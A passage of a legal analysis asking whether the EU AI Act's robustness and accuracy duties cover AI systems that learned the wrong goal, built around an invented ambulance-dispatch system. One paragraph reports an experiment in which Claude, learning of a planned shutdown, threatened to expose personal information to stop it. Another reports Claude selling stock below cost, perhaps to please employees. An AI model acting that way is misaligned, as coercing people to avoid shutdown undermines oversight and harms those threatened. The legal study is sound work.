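A car with automatic braking might fail to brake for an oddly shaped lorry stopped in heavy rain because its object detector doesn't recognise the lorry, even though the camera works and the software runs as its programmers intended. The detector then has a performance insufficiency, and the rain and the lorry's shape are the triggering condition. If the detector did recognise the lorry and the car braked as hard as its specification required, but the engineers had specified too little braking for this situation, the problem would be an insufficiency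 of specification. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives another example, an automated driving function that can't handle uncommon motorway signs because its specification left them out.

This seems to fit a wrong goal better than "abnormal condition" does, because it doesn't require anything to be broken. The suburb's distant emergencies work much like a triggering condition. Engineers following ISO 21448 also look for hazardous scenarios that nobody yet knows about. The suburb's calls were such a scenario for the invented provider before the suburb opened.

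The two subtypes fit less well. The invented dispatch system has the technical capability to choose by urgency, so its preference for the nearest call is hard to classify as a performance insufficiency. And if the specification says "most urgent call first", it is complete, even though the system pursues the wrong goal.

One way to close this gap is to treat the training data as part of the specification. ISO/IEC describe functions built with machine learning as "less specification-driven" than other software, because observed data define their behaviour, and list the "non-existence of an a priori specification" among the problems of checking them. If data serve as a specification, then a record that hardly ever separates urgency from distance is an incomplete one. A wrong goal would then be an insufficiency of specification in the trained component, even if the whole product was soundly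 specified. This reading extends the term, though reasonably. It would also put wrong goals in the category for which ISO 21448 gives the least help. *Risk Management Core* (2023) finds that the standard gives general guidelines for identifying performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for insufficiencies of specification.

Engineers' usage is mixed on whether "fault" covers hazards of this kind. A provider might argue that it doesn't, because engineers needed a new term for them. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives this some support by distinguishing functional insufficiencies from the systematic failures and errors of ISO 26262. But Czarnecki and Kuwajima refer to "safety faults stemming from specification insufficiencies", and trace a path from an insufficiency, through errors in a component's output, to hazardous behaviour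 by the car, which is close to the older chain of fault, error and failure. The existence of ISO 21448 shows that car makers found one standard too narrow, which is weak evidence about what "fault" means elsewhere.

### Newer standards for AI

Standards bodies are now adapting both traditions to AI. In technical report TR 5469, which sets no requirements, ISO/IEC say that if training data do not cover important cases, "the derived models are incorrect". On that view, the invented dispatch model was already incorrect when it left the provider, whatever its test score.

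A series of technical specifications, TS 22440, is to succeed the report. BSI, the British standards body, says the series is needed because existing general standards on functional safety do not comprehensively cover AI in safety-critical systems. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it. According to BSI, it will cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. DIN, the German standards body, states in its notice for Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, that the document will contain requirements and that engineers should use it with the applicable functional safety standards. Part 1 will therefore probably keep much of those standards' vocabulary, including the term "abnormal condition". The series is unfinished, and comments on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence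 — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed in April 2026.

The car industry has kept its two categories. The August 2024 draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctioning AI, and ISO 21448 to cover functional insufficiencies in AI. An annex on development measures includes the heading "Alignment of intention", but the annex is only informative. The planned successor, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, was at an early stage in October 2026. It uses broader language, and its scope is undesired behaviour of the vehicle "due to AI errors". That phrase is only weak evidence that engineers call a wrong goal an error, but the argument will be easier to make if the finished vocabulary counts functional insufficiencies as AI errors.

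### Robustness as a technical term

The sentence about errors and faults is part of Article 15's rules on robustness, which also has several technical meanings. Avižienis and colleagues define robustness as dependability with respect to external faults. Their taxonomy is the one that most clearly classifies a learned preference for the nearest call as a fault, but the fault is internal, so it falls outside their definition of robustness. That definition can't be the one that applies in Article 15, which expressly includes errors and faults inside the system.

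SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)* reproduces an older software engineering definition of robustness as the degree to which a system functions correctly despite "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". A call from the invented new suburb is a valid input and not an especially stressful condition.

The international vocabulary for AI, ISO/IEC 22989 (*Information technology*, 2022), defines robustness more broadly, as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. The European standards organisation CEN adopted it unchanged in June 2023, but that alone doesn't give providers a presumption of conformity with the Act. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) find the same definition in a technical report on neural networks. They consider such definitions too abstract to use until someone specifies which aspect of performance must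 remain stable, and under which changes.

Performance also has two meanings. Software engineers typically use the word for speed and efficiency, while AI engineers use it for how well a system does its intended tasks, according to the entry on the quality standard ISO/IEC 25059 by arc42, a software documentation project. The invented dispatch system does well on speed throughout the city, but its performance in the AI sense falls in the new suburb. It is therefore not robust, whether the cause was a fault, an insufficiency or something else.

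But robustness in this sense only means maintaining a level of performance. Suppose the invented system had been deployed in a city where urgency and distance had always conflicted in 40% of decisions, and its provider had tested it there. It would have performed as badly in the tests as in use, so its performance would have been stable. Tamponi and colleagues note that evaluating robustness assumes a trained system with established performance under standard conditions. If a wrong goal already affects performance under those conditions, a robustness test has no better level to compare it with.

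### Correct relative to what?

All these definitions need a standard of correctness. In the taxonomy, the standard is the system's function. In functional safety it is mainly the specification, and for AI engineers it is the intended task. During training, developers also compare the system with a training objective, the score they train it to improve. An engineer's choice of standard matters only when the standards disagree, because the same behaviour then gets different labels.

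The table applies these terms to the same decision by the hypothetical dispatch system, which sends the ambulance to the nearby patient with an ankle injury first. The specification and the training objective each appear twice because the provider could have written them differently.

| Compared with | What it asks for | Label for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Most urgent call first | Failure, with a fault in the trained system |
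| Written specification | Shortest average response time | Compliant, but possibly a sign of a specification fault |
| Intended purpose | Help for the most urgent patient first | Failure, even if the specification allowed it |
| Training objective | Agreement with doctors' ratings of urgency | Error, though rare enough in training to cost little |
| Training objective | Short response times | Correct, with any fault in the objective itself |

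For the case in the last row, the provider's engineers could truthfully report that the system had made no error, while the ambulance service reported a failure.

The Act's definition of intended purpose relies on the provider's documents, which brings the third row closer to the first two. But in the taxonomy, the documents can be wrong about a system's function. Even under the Act, an internal engineering specification can conflict with the claims in the sales brochure.

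Official guidance has not yet settled which comparison counts. A non-binding guide to robustness from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), discusses errors, failures and inconsistencies together and does not define them separately. Its example is a system for promoting employees that lacks information about some of them, which would be an error by almost any standard.

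## Whether "errors, faults or inconsistencies" covers a wrong goal

Engineers may call the invented dispatch system's preference for the nearest call a fault, an insufficiency or neither, depending on their field. These labels do not bind a court, which would have to interpret the first subparagraph of Article 15(4). That subparagraph requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that may occur in the system or its environment.

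No court has yet decided whether "errors, faults or inconsistencies" covers a wrong goal. The arguments that it does are fairly strong if the goal conflicts with the purpose the provider declared, and weak otherwise.

### How the Court of Justice reads a law

The Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what the Act means. It considers a provision's wording, its context and the purpose of the law that contains it. If a law leaves a word undefined, the Court usually starts from the word's everyday meaning. In *CILFIT* (1982), the Court held that EU law has its own terminology and that all the language versions of an EU law are equally authentic, so interpreting the law involves comparing them. If the versions conflict, the Court looks to the law's purpose and general scheme.

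Where an article's wording allows more than one reading, recitals carry a lot of weight. Nolte and colleagues describe them as "highly authoritative" in the Court's case law and expect them to be a likely starting point for any judge dealing with Article 15. But a recital has no binding force and cannot justify reading an article against its wording, as the Court held in *Nilsson* (1998). The Court sometimes looks at drafting history too, usually to confirm a reading it has reached in other ways.

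Nolte and colleagues also follow the principle that legal terms don't necessarily match technical ones. So neither the provider of the invented dispatch system nor an authority can settle the question just by citing an engineering definition. The provider might cite the one used by functional safety engineers, who define a fault as an abnormal condition, and the authority might cite a broader one.

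### The wording in four languages

The English, French, German and Spanish texts of Article 15(4) use these words:

| Language | "errors" | "faults" | "inconsistencies" | "may occur" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | errors | faults | inconsistencies | may occur |
| French | erreurs | défaillances | incohérences | pouvant survenir |
| German | Fehler | Störungen | Unstimmigkeiten | auftreten können |
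| Spanish | errores | fallos | incoherencias | pueden surgir |

The versions differ most on "faults". The Council of the EU's French text uses *défaillances*, which means failures or breakdowns. French-speaking reliability engineers use that word for the failure at the end of the causal chain, and a different word for the fault that starts it. The Council's German text uses *Störungen*, which means disturbances or malfunctions, and its Spanish text uses *fallos*, which can mean faults or failures. If the legislators were following the engineers' distinction between fault, error and failure, these translations don't preserve it.

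All three translations suggest that something has stopped working normally, which doesn't describe a system that has favoured the nearest call since delivery. The next subparagraph of Article 15(4) supports this reading, because the French, German and Spanish texts build their phrases for "fail-safe plans" from the same words they use for "faults" (*Störungssicherheitspläne* in German, for instance). An authority that relied on "faults" alone would therefore find it hard to argue that the provision covers such a system.

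"Inconsistencies" does not fit a wrong goal much better. The German version uses *Unstimmigkeiten*, which means discrepancies, and an authority could point to one between what the provider promises in its documents and what the system pursues. But the inconsistency has to occur within the system or its operating environment, and a sales brochure is part of neither. The word more naturally describes two location sensors that give conflicting readings.

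Of the three terms, "errors" is the most likely to cover a wrong goal. In everyday language, sending an ambulance to a sprained ankle before a cardiac arrest is an error, whatever caused it. The German *Fehler* is broader still, covering both mistakes and faults. German product liability law also uses it for defects, including design defects.

Paragraph 5 offers further support. It covers attacks that use inputs designed to cause an AI model "to make a mistake". For "mistake", the Spanish text uses *error* and the German text uses *Fehler*, the same words that paragraph 4 uses for errors. The French text has *induire en erreur*, but that is just the ordinary idiom for misleading someone. Such an attack can work without anything inside the model breaking. The model's answer is wrong because it isn't the one the system was supposed to give. If this is an error in paragraph 5, it's hard to see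 why a wrong ranking of patients can't be one in paragraph 4.

The English drafters seem unlikely to have meant different things by "errors" in paragraph 4 and "mistake" in paragraph 5, though a provider could argue that they did. The German and Spanish texts don't preserve any difference between the two words.

### Whether a goal can "occur"

The provider has a better argument based on the verb "occur". The invented system already preferred the nearest call at delivery and still does, so the preference is not something that happened to it. In English, "occur" can also mean "be found", as when a mineral occurs in a rock. But the French *survenir* and the Spanish *surgir* describe things that arise, and the French text requires resilience *en cas d'erreurs*, in the event of errors. Together, the four versions seem to be about events, while a learned goal is a lasting condition.

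An authority can accept all of this and still succeed, because a wrong ranking of two particular calls occurs at a particular time, even if the goal itself does not. In the hypothetical new suburb, this happens in about two out of five decisions.

However, this reply changes what the provider must do. If the errors are individual wrong rankings, Article 15(4) requires the system to be resilient to them. When the trained model ranks the calls wrongly, the crew should still reach the right patient, or the harm should at least stay small. That is not a duty to give the system the right goal. The legislators asked only for resilience here, although in Article 10(3) they required training, validation and testing data to be "free of errors" to the best extent possible.

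In practice, the difference may be small. When a model makes the same kind of error in two out of five decisions, retraining it is probably the most sensible way to make the system resilient. But a provider that kept the flawed model and reliably caught its bad rankings could argue that it had complied with Article 15(4).

### Whether resilience presupposes a sound system

On one reading, Article 15(4) protects a good system from disturbances and does not address a system that was wrong from the start. People usually call something resilient when it is sound to begin with and withstands a shock. Nolte and colleagues summarise robustness and cybersecurity under the Act as "resilience against performance disruptions", and performance can be disrupted only if the system performed well before. The robustness tests that Tamponi and colleagues describe also need an established level of performance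 to start from. The robustness guide by the Spanish supervisor AESIA lists preserving the accuracy achieved in training, testing and validation as one aim of robustness.

Part of the answer is that the invented dispatch system did have a level of performance to preserve. Its choices were usually right in the provider's tests and became much worse when the suburb opened. Nolte and colleagues match the Act's robustness requirement to what researchers call non-adversarial robustness, the ability to maintain performance despite noise or shifts in the data. They mention a hospital whose new X-ray machine changes how the images look. The new suburb similarly changes the mix of emergencies. Under AESIA's guide, accuracy should also hold up especially on inputs that were absent from the training and validation data but lie within the system's domain, which fairly describes the suburb's calls.

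If that is right, an authority only has to show that performance fell for an unintentional reason, and doesn't have to prove what the model's goal was.

Article 15 never mentions distribution shift, which critics of this reading can cite against it. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements. Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research found that 27 of these directly concern risks specific to AI, and the paper uses their labels to derive a list of 40 sources of risk. It concludes that the requirements don't explicitly address distribution shift or emergent behaviour. But the paper includes only risks that can be traced directly to the text of the articles, leaves out the recitals, and calls its list a minimum. It is good evidence that the words "distribution shift" are missing, but not of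 how broadly a court should read "errors".

The argument from distribution shift also doesn't help in a city where conflicts between urgency and distance have always been common, because the distribution doesn't shift there.

Another answer, which also covers that city, is that Article 15 regulates systems, and a system is more than its trained model. Nolte and colleagues list user interfaces, sensors, databases and the steps that process a model's inputs and outputs as possible components. They expect all of these to contribute to the system's robustness, particularly when some fail. A dispatch system can therefore be resilient even if its model ranks patients wrongly, just as a hospital can be resilient to a bad doctor. On this reading, the "sound system" is the whole product, and the disturbance comes from one of its parts.

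This works less well when the product is little more than a model with a text box. Such a system has hardly any other parts that could be resilient to the model's errors, so the duty comes close to requiring a better model.

The strictness of the standard also supports covering wrong goals. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors but only "resilient" to attacks, and Nolte and colleagues suggest this is because providers mostly control the causes of errors. That applies to a wrong goal, since the provider of the invented system chose which emergencies to train and test it on. "As possible" also makes a broad reading less alarming, because a provider doesn't breach Article 15(4) by failing to do the impossible.

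### Arguments for a narrower reading

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) make the clearest published statement against coverage in *Regulating AI Agents*, a legal analysis of how the Act deals with AI systems that act on their own. They think robustness suits such agents better than accuracy or consistency does, because it doesn't presuppose a fixed standard of correctness. But they find that the Act implements robustness narrowly, mainly as resilience to technical faults, so failures such as "changes in the objectives of agents" and the "pursuit of goals in unintended ways" remain "largely out of scope".

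This conclusion deserves weight, but less than its plain wording suggests. It takes up one sentence, and the works cited for it are about the technology and economics of AI agents, not the interpretation of EU law. Gardhouse and colleagues infer the narrow scope mostly from the clauses on redundancy and feedback loops that follow the first subparagraph. They don't examine what "errors" means or compare the language versions. A "change" in objectives is also a different problem from the invented dispatch system's, because its objective has never changed.

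Gardhouse and colleagues also give an example that points the other way. Pricing algorithms at German petrol stations learned to collude, which raised margins at drivers' expense. They write that Article 15 "gestures toward this kind of concern" by requiring resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The algorithms had not broken down, so if the requirement can cover them, it isn't limited to breakdowns.

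Their scepticism is more convincing for general-purpose agents. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude access to a simulated company's emails and a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The emails showed that managers planned to shut the model down, and it threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. Gardhouse and colleagues say it had identified its goal correctly but pursued it by means no reasonable user would have intended. A court could call this an error only by reading a ban on blackmail into the intended purpose, since hardly any provider would think of writing one down. A court might well do so, but it wouldn't need to with the dispatch system, because the instructions state how the system should rank calls.

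Three more arguments for a narrow reading come from elsewhere in the Act.

The remedies in the second subparagraph, backup and fail-safe plans, are suited to breakdowns. A backup copy of the hypothetical dispatch model would choose the same wrong patient. These remedies suggest that the legislators had breakdowns in mind, but the remedies are optional, and the first subparagraph separately requires "technical and organisational measures" without restricting their type.

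Articles 14 and 15(4) use different words to list what can go wrong, and the difference doesn't show that Article 15(4) excludes a system that works but does something surprising. A provider could argue that the legislators meant to exclude such systems, because Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can detect anomalies, dysfunctions and "unexpected performance", and Article 15(4) omits that last phrase. But Article 15(4) omits "dysfunctions" too, and nobody would conclude that a robust system may ignore dysfunctions.

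Recital 110, which explains the rules for general-purpose AI models, mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that international discussions have identified. A provider could argue that the legislators knew how to write about wrong goals and did so only for general-purpose models. But they added the rules on those models late in the negotiations, whereas "errors, faults or inconsistencies" was already in the Commission's 2021 proposal, so probably nobody compared the two passages and decided to leave alignment out of Article 15. Recital 110 is also about systemic risks, such as people losing control of very capable models, and an ambulance service can have a wrong-goal problem without facing a risk of that kind.

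### Recital 75 and the purpose of the rules

The best textual support for reading the phrase to cover a wrong goal is artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 75*. It states that high-risk systems need to withstand "harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour" that stems from limitations in the systems or their environment, such as errors, faults, inconsistencies and "unexpected situations".

This helps an authority because it focuses on the system's behaviour rather than on broken parts. Leaving a patient with a cardiac arrest to wait is clearly harmful behaviour. In the recital, the three nouns in Article 15(4) are also examples of a wider problem. The opening of a new suburb could count as an unexpected situation, at least for a provider that hadn't considered it.

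The provider has two answers. One is that the article doesn't mention "unexpected situations", and its list isn't introduced by "such as" or "for example". Under *Nilsson*, a court can't use the recital to add a fourth item to that list. But it can use the recital to choose between a narrow and a broad meaning of "errors", because the wording allows both.

The other answer is that the recital treats errors and faults as causes, and harmful behaviour as their result. Its last sentence mentions "erroneous decisions" and "wrong or biased outputs" among the consequences of poor protection. If a wrong decision is a consequence, it can't also be the error that causes it. The preference for the nearest call isn't obviously a "limitation" either, since the system can tell a cardiac arrest from a sprained ankle.

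This is probably the provider's best argument from the recital, but it isn't decisive. The wrong ranking exists inside the system before the order goes out to the crew, so the ranking can count as the error and the order as its consequence. Most people would also say the system has a limitation, because the model learned from a record in which urgency and distance seldom conflicted, and it works well only on emergencies where the two don't conflict.

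At least one supervisor, AESIA, takes the recital's emphasis on behaviour seriously. Its guide begins by stating that a high-risk system must be ready to minimise and prevent harmful and undesirable behaviour. The guide connects robustness with desirable properties such as "relevance", which concerns how strongly each input affects the output. It calls evaluating relevance essential for confirming that a system's accuracy rests on the right factors. In the invented dispatch system, this evaluation would show that distance outweighs urgency. Another property, "reachability", concerns whether an agent's decisions take it to the states it is meant to reach or into failure states it should avoid. The guide is not binding and doesn't discuss wrong goals as such, but a provider who followed it might well find one.

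The purpose of the rules also supports reading the phrase to cover a wrong goal. Nolte and colleagues connect Article 15 with the Act's aim of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and with the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019. Under those guidelines, which Nolte and colleagues regard as the Act's conceptual basis, AI systems should "reliably behave as intended". A patient who waits too long suffers the same harm whether the dispatch system crashed or gave priority to somebody closer, so requiring resilience only against the crash would serve the aim of protecting health poorly.

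An argument from purpose needs limits, though. Every harmful AI system undermines the aim of protecting health. If that were enough for a breach of Article 15(4), the words "errors, faults or inconsistencies" would be superfluous. Providers also face fines for breaches, and courts are reluctant to let authorities punish a company on the basis of a purpose the company had to guess. So the purpose can decide a close question in favour of a broad reading of "errors", but an authority still has to identify an error.

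### When objectives differ from the purpose

Recital 12 accepts that the objectives of an AI system may differ from its intended purpose. Both sides can use this.

An authority can argue that the Act already recognises the gap on which its case depends, and can cite the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system in support. The guidelines describe implicit objectives as unstated goals that people can deduce from a system's behaviour, and which may arise from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment. The invented dispatch system's preference for the nearest call is an implicit objective in this sense, so a provider can hardly claim that the idea of a system's "own" goal has no place in the law.

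The provider can reply that recital 12 treats a difference between a system's objectives and its intended purpose as normal. The recital mentions the difference when explaining what an AI system is, and does not suggest that it is a fault. The Commission's guidelines give the harmless example of a company's virtual assistant, whose objective might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help a particular department with its work. If every such difference were an error, almost every AI system on the market would have one, because developers nearly always train systems on a measurable substitute for what they want.

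The reply is correct, but it doesn't help the provider in the dispatch case. The assistant's objective serves its purpose because accurate answers help the department, whereas the dispatch system's objective defeats its purpose whenever the nearest patient is not the most urgent one. A workable test would thus be whether the gap produces wrong results, judged by the intended purpose, rather than whether a gap exists. On this test, the errors are the wrong rankings and the goal explains them, which fits the conclusion about the verb "occur".

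### How the wording developed

The language of errors and inconsistencies predates the Act. In its White Paper on AI of February 2020, the Commission wanted systems to be able to deal with errors or inconsistencies "during all life cycle phases", and in the same passage it called for development that makes AI systems behave reliably as intended. At that stage, coping with errors was one part of making systems do what people intended. The reference to all phases suggests that the Commission was thinking of problems that arise before delivery as well as after it.

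The White Paper still treated resistance to attacks as part of robustness and accuracy. Nolte and colleagues found that the Commission's proposal of April 2021 was the first official document to separate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and that it moved attacks to cybersecurity. This left robustness to cover problems with unintentional causes.

The 2021 proposal added "faults" to the list and required systems to be "resilient as regards" all three. The article left out the reference to behaving as intended. A provider could read this as a decision to drop the broader duty, but the idea may just have moved to the definitions, where the proposal defined performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. In the proposal's explanatory memorandum, the Commission also recalled an October 2020 call for measures to deal with the "partially autonomous behaviour" and unpredictability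 of certain AI systems. That shows some awareness of the general problem, though the passage isn't tied to Article 15.

In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed the stricter wording "as resilient as possible" and a reference to technical and organisational measures. The final text includes both and leaves "errors, faults or inconsistencies" unchanged.

Two changes to the definition of an AI system matter more. The 2021 proposal defined an AI system as software that works towards "human-defined objectives". The final Act drops "human-defined" and says the objectives may be "explicit or implicit". This allows for a goal that no human chose, whereas under the proposal the provider of the invented system could have argued that the system's only objective was the one its engineers had set.

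The recital on robustness also changed. Under the 2021 version, systems were meant to be resilient against both risks connected to their limitations and malicious actions that might compromise their security "and result in harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour". This most naturally read as saying that attackers caused the undesirable behaviour. The final recital 75 no longer mentions malicious actions and focuses mainly on undesirable behaviour that results from a system's own limitations.

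Between 2021 and 2024, the legislators broadened the text around Article 15(4) in ways that make it fit wrong goals better, but they did not change its key words. This mildly supports reading "errors, faults or inconsistencies" to cover a wrong goal. The support would be stronger if there were any sign that the legislators had wrong goals in mind.

### Three cases

How the arguments apply depends on where the goal went wrong. The estimates below are rough, and it will be years before anyone can check them against a judgment. Article 15 binds nobody before December 2027. A dispute then has to reach a national court, and that court has to refer the question to the Court of Justice, which usually takes more than a year to answer, so a first judgment before 2030 would be quick.

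**The system learned a goal other than the one specified.** This is the main version of the dispatch example. According to the provider's documents, the system ranks calls by urgency. The doctors' feedback in training was correct, but the system still learned to prefer the nearest call. The stronger reading is that Article 15 covers this case. The wrong rankings are errors in the everyday sense, they arise inside the system, and they are wrong by the standard in the provider's own documents. Performance also fell when conditions changed, so a court could find a breach without deciding whether resilience presupposes a sound system. The main obstacles to this reading are the words for "faults" in the other languages, which suggest breakdowns, and the causal structure of recital 75. The chance that the Court would include this case is perhaps two in three. It would be somewhat lower if the system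 had performed just as badly in the provider's tests, because an authority would then have to argue that the rest of the system should have coped with the model's errors.

**The provider specified the wrong objective.** Suppose the provider's documents still promise ranking by urgency, but its engineers rewarded the system for short response times, and the system learned exactly that. The provider could say that the only error was a human one, made before the system existed, and so not "within the system". This case is only slightly harder than one where training goes astray, because the rankings are just as wrong when judged by the same promise. It would be strange to excuse the provider because the mistake was its own, particularly if, as Nolte and colleagues suggest, the strict standard reflects how much control providers have. Coverage still looks slightly more likely than not.

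**The system serves the declared purpose but not what the deployer wanted.** Now suppose the provider's documents mention only the shortest average response time, but the ambulance service bought the system believing it would put the most urgent patients first. Under the Act's definition, the system performs well because it achieves the purpose its provider declared, which doesn't include the deployer's unwritten expectations. An authority could still cite the word "harmful" in recital 75, since patients suffer whatever the provider promised. But the article requires an error, fault or inconsistency, and a system that does what its provider said it would do doesn't seem to have one. The Court would very probably hold that Article 15(4) doesn't cover this case, though other duties in the Act may apply.

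The boundary between this case and the others depends on everything the provider has published or said to sell the system. If a sales slide promised "the most urgent patients first", the ambulance service's expectation was part of the declared purpose, and this is again a case in which the provider specified the wrong objective.

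## How accuracy and robustness are measured, and what the measures show

An authority may be able to act against a system that pursues the wrong goal without proving an "error" or a "fault", because Article 15(1) also requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. If accuracy means doing what the system is for, the hypothetical dispatch system could breach this duty just by choosing the wrong patient too often.

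### Accuracy and the intended purpose

The Act doesn't define accuracy. In machine learning, the word usually means the share of a system's answers that are correct. The Commission used it more broadly in 2025, when it asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) note in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that the request describes accuracy as a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed" and distinguishes it from statistical accuracy. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) also reads accuracy as performance, which Article 3(18) defines as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose.

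The Act's rules on technical documentation support this reading. Nolte and colleagues note that Annex IV requires the provider to state the overall accuracy it expects in relation to the system's intended purpose.

The invented provider states in its documents that the system ranks calls by urgency, so that is the intended purpose. A system that ranks calls by distance achieves this purpose only when the nearest call is also the most urgent, so its accuracy is low wherever these are often different calls. To make this case against the provider, the authority doesn't have to show why the system ranks calls wrongly, or decide whether a lasting preference can "occur".

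The provider still has some room to argue. Paragraph 1 requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which allows for some wrong choices. The word "designed" in the Commission's request is also ambiguous. If its engineers had rewarded the system for short response times, the provider could claim to have designed it for speed. But the request instructs the people writing the standards, and a court would more likely rely on "intended purpose", which the Act defines.

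### Tasks with no single right answer

Gardhouse and colleagues object that measuring accuracy requires a clear standard for judging outputs, which many tasks for AI agents lack. Their example is an agent that allocates limited housing assistance. It has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so no single allocation is unambiguously correct. They add that requiring consistency doesn't help, because evaluators usually measure it as variation in accuracy or robustness, and it therefore has the same limits.

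This objection has little force against the dispatch system, because doctors can agree in most cases on which of two calls is more urgent. It is stronger for general-purpose agents, but a task with no single right answer can still have wrong ones. If the housing agent favoured applicants whose surnames came early in the alphabet, an authority could call its decisions inaccurate without settling how to balance efficiency and fairness. The authority could count how many allocations fell outside the range that competent housing officers would accept. This would catch a badly wrong goal but might miss a subtler one, such as giving efficiency slightly too much weight.

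Some open-ended tasks also have a measurable result. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine, with instructions to choose the stock, set prices and make a profit. Although no item had a correct price, the task as a whole could be judged by profit, and Claude lost money. It repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked.

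The financial loss alone doesn't show whether Claude was bad at business or was pursuing something other than profit, such as pleasing the employees. Accuracy scores have the same limitation, even for much simpler tasks.

### The dispatch system's scores

According to Nolte and colleagues, engineers commonly measure robustness by comparing a model's accuracy on data that resemble its training data with its accuracy on altered or shifted data. The smaller the difference, the more robust the model.

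For the invented dispatch system, both scores depend on how often the nearer of two waiting calls is also the more urgent. Call this share *a*. The system picks the nearer call 99% of the time, so it is right in 99% of the decisions where the nearer call is more urgent, and in 1% of the others. Its accuracy is therefore:

accuracy = 0.99*a* + 0.01(1 − *a*)

In the provider's tests, *a* was 0.95, which gives an accuracy of 94.1%. After the new suburb opens, *a* falls to 0.60 and accuracy to 59.8%, not much better than tossing a coin, even though the system is still just as good at reaching the nearest call.

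| | Provider's tests | After the suburb opens |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer call is the more urgent | 95% | 60% |
| System picks the nearer call | 99% | 99% |
| System picks the more urgent call | 94.1% | 59.8% |
| The same, where the nearer call is more urgent | 99% | 99% |
| The same, where the farther call is more urgent | 1% | 1% |

The difference of 34.3 percentage points would count as poor robustness by almost any standard, but its size depends on the emergencies as much as on the system. The formula simplifies to 0.01 + 0.98*a*, so the difference between the two scores is always 0.98 times the change in *a*. In a city where the nearer call was the more urgent in 60% of decisions during both testing and use, the system would score 59.8% both times.

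The accuracy duty is therefore most useful in that city. An authority there could still argue that 59.8% was never an appropriate level for choosing which patient gets an ambulance.

A capability failure could produce the same scores. A second invented system does try to rank calls by urgency, but it learned from calls by members of the public and often misunderstands the medical terms that staff use when they call from the suburb's nursing homes. Its accuracy could also fall from 94.1% to 59.8%, and it would then get the same score on the usual measure of robustness as the system with the wrong goal.

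Scoring calls separately by whether the more urgent one is nearer or farther would help distinguish the two systems. The system that prefers the nearest call is right 99% of the time when the more urgent call is nearer and 1% of the time when it is farther. If the second system's mistakes have nothing to do with distance, it is right about 59.8% of the time in both groups.

The provider could have noticed this pattern even before delivery, because its list of test mistakes contained good evidence of a wrong goal, although the overall score looked fine. In 1,000 test decisions, the nearest-call system makes about 59 mistakes, and in about 50 of them it picks the nearer call when the farther one is more urgent. If the 59 mistakes were unrelated to distance, the system would instead have picked the farther call in about 56 of them, because the nearer call was more urgent in 95% of the tests.

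This evidence is also limited, because a system that couldn't judge urgency at all, and relied on distance instead, would make the same mistakes. To rule this out, an inspector could check whether the system's estimates of urgency are correct. The result matters for how to fix the system and whether the provider has an excuse, but the system is equally inaccurate either way.

### Consistency over time

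The Act does not specify how to measure consistent performance. Nolte and colleagues report that researchers often use variance, which measures how far a series of scores spreads around its average. Low variance in accuracy over time would mean that the system performs consistently.

Suppose the provider of the dispatch system measures its accuracy every month, and the suburb opens halfway through the year. If we ignore chance variation, the provider gets six scores of 94.1% and six of 59.8%. The average is about 77%, and every score is about 17 percentage points away from it. With a spread this large, an authority could reasonably call the system's performance inconsistent.

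In the following year, all twelve scores are 59.8% and the variance is zero, although the system chooses just as badly as in the months after the suburb opened. Variance shows only whether performance changed during the chosen period. To find a system that is consistently wrong, an authority has to compare its score with an appropriate level of accuracy or the level the provider declared.

Real scores also vary for harmless reasons, such as which calls happen to come in that month. Nolte and colleagues think the acceptable amount of variation depends on the context, and they want standards or Commission guidelines to explain how to determine it.

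The words "throughout their lifecycle" are more useful to an authority than any particular measure of variance. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't define "lifecycle", which might cover only the time a system is in use or also its design. Both readings include the months after the suburb opened, so the provider can't answer a complaint about those months just by producing its test results from before delivery.

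The provider might argue that the suburb was outside the system's intended purpose, which covers the conditions of use. That could work if the instructions had warned against using the system where distant calls are often the most urgent. But a provider that knew enough to write this warning would also have known about the wrong goal. A general statement that the system was tested on the older city would be less convincing, because cities grow and ambulance services have to cover the new parts.

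### How the choice of metric can hide a wrong goal

The provider chooses which accuracy metrics to declare in the instructions for use. If the provider in the invented example declared only average response time, it would see no drop in measured performance from the wrong goal. The longer drives to the suburb might raise the average, but sending crews to the most urgent call first would usually raise it further, so a system with the right goal would score worse.

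Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that Annex IV requires the provider to justify why its metrics are appropriate for the system. If the provider promises in its documents that the system will rank calls by urgency, response time is hard to justify as the only metric. If it promises only faster responses, the metric fits the declared purpose, and the accuracy duty has the same gap as the duty on errors and faults.

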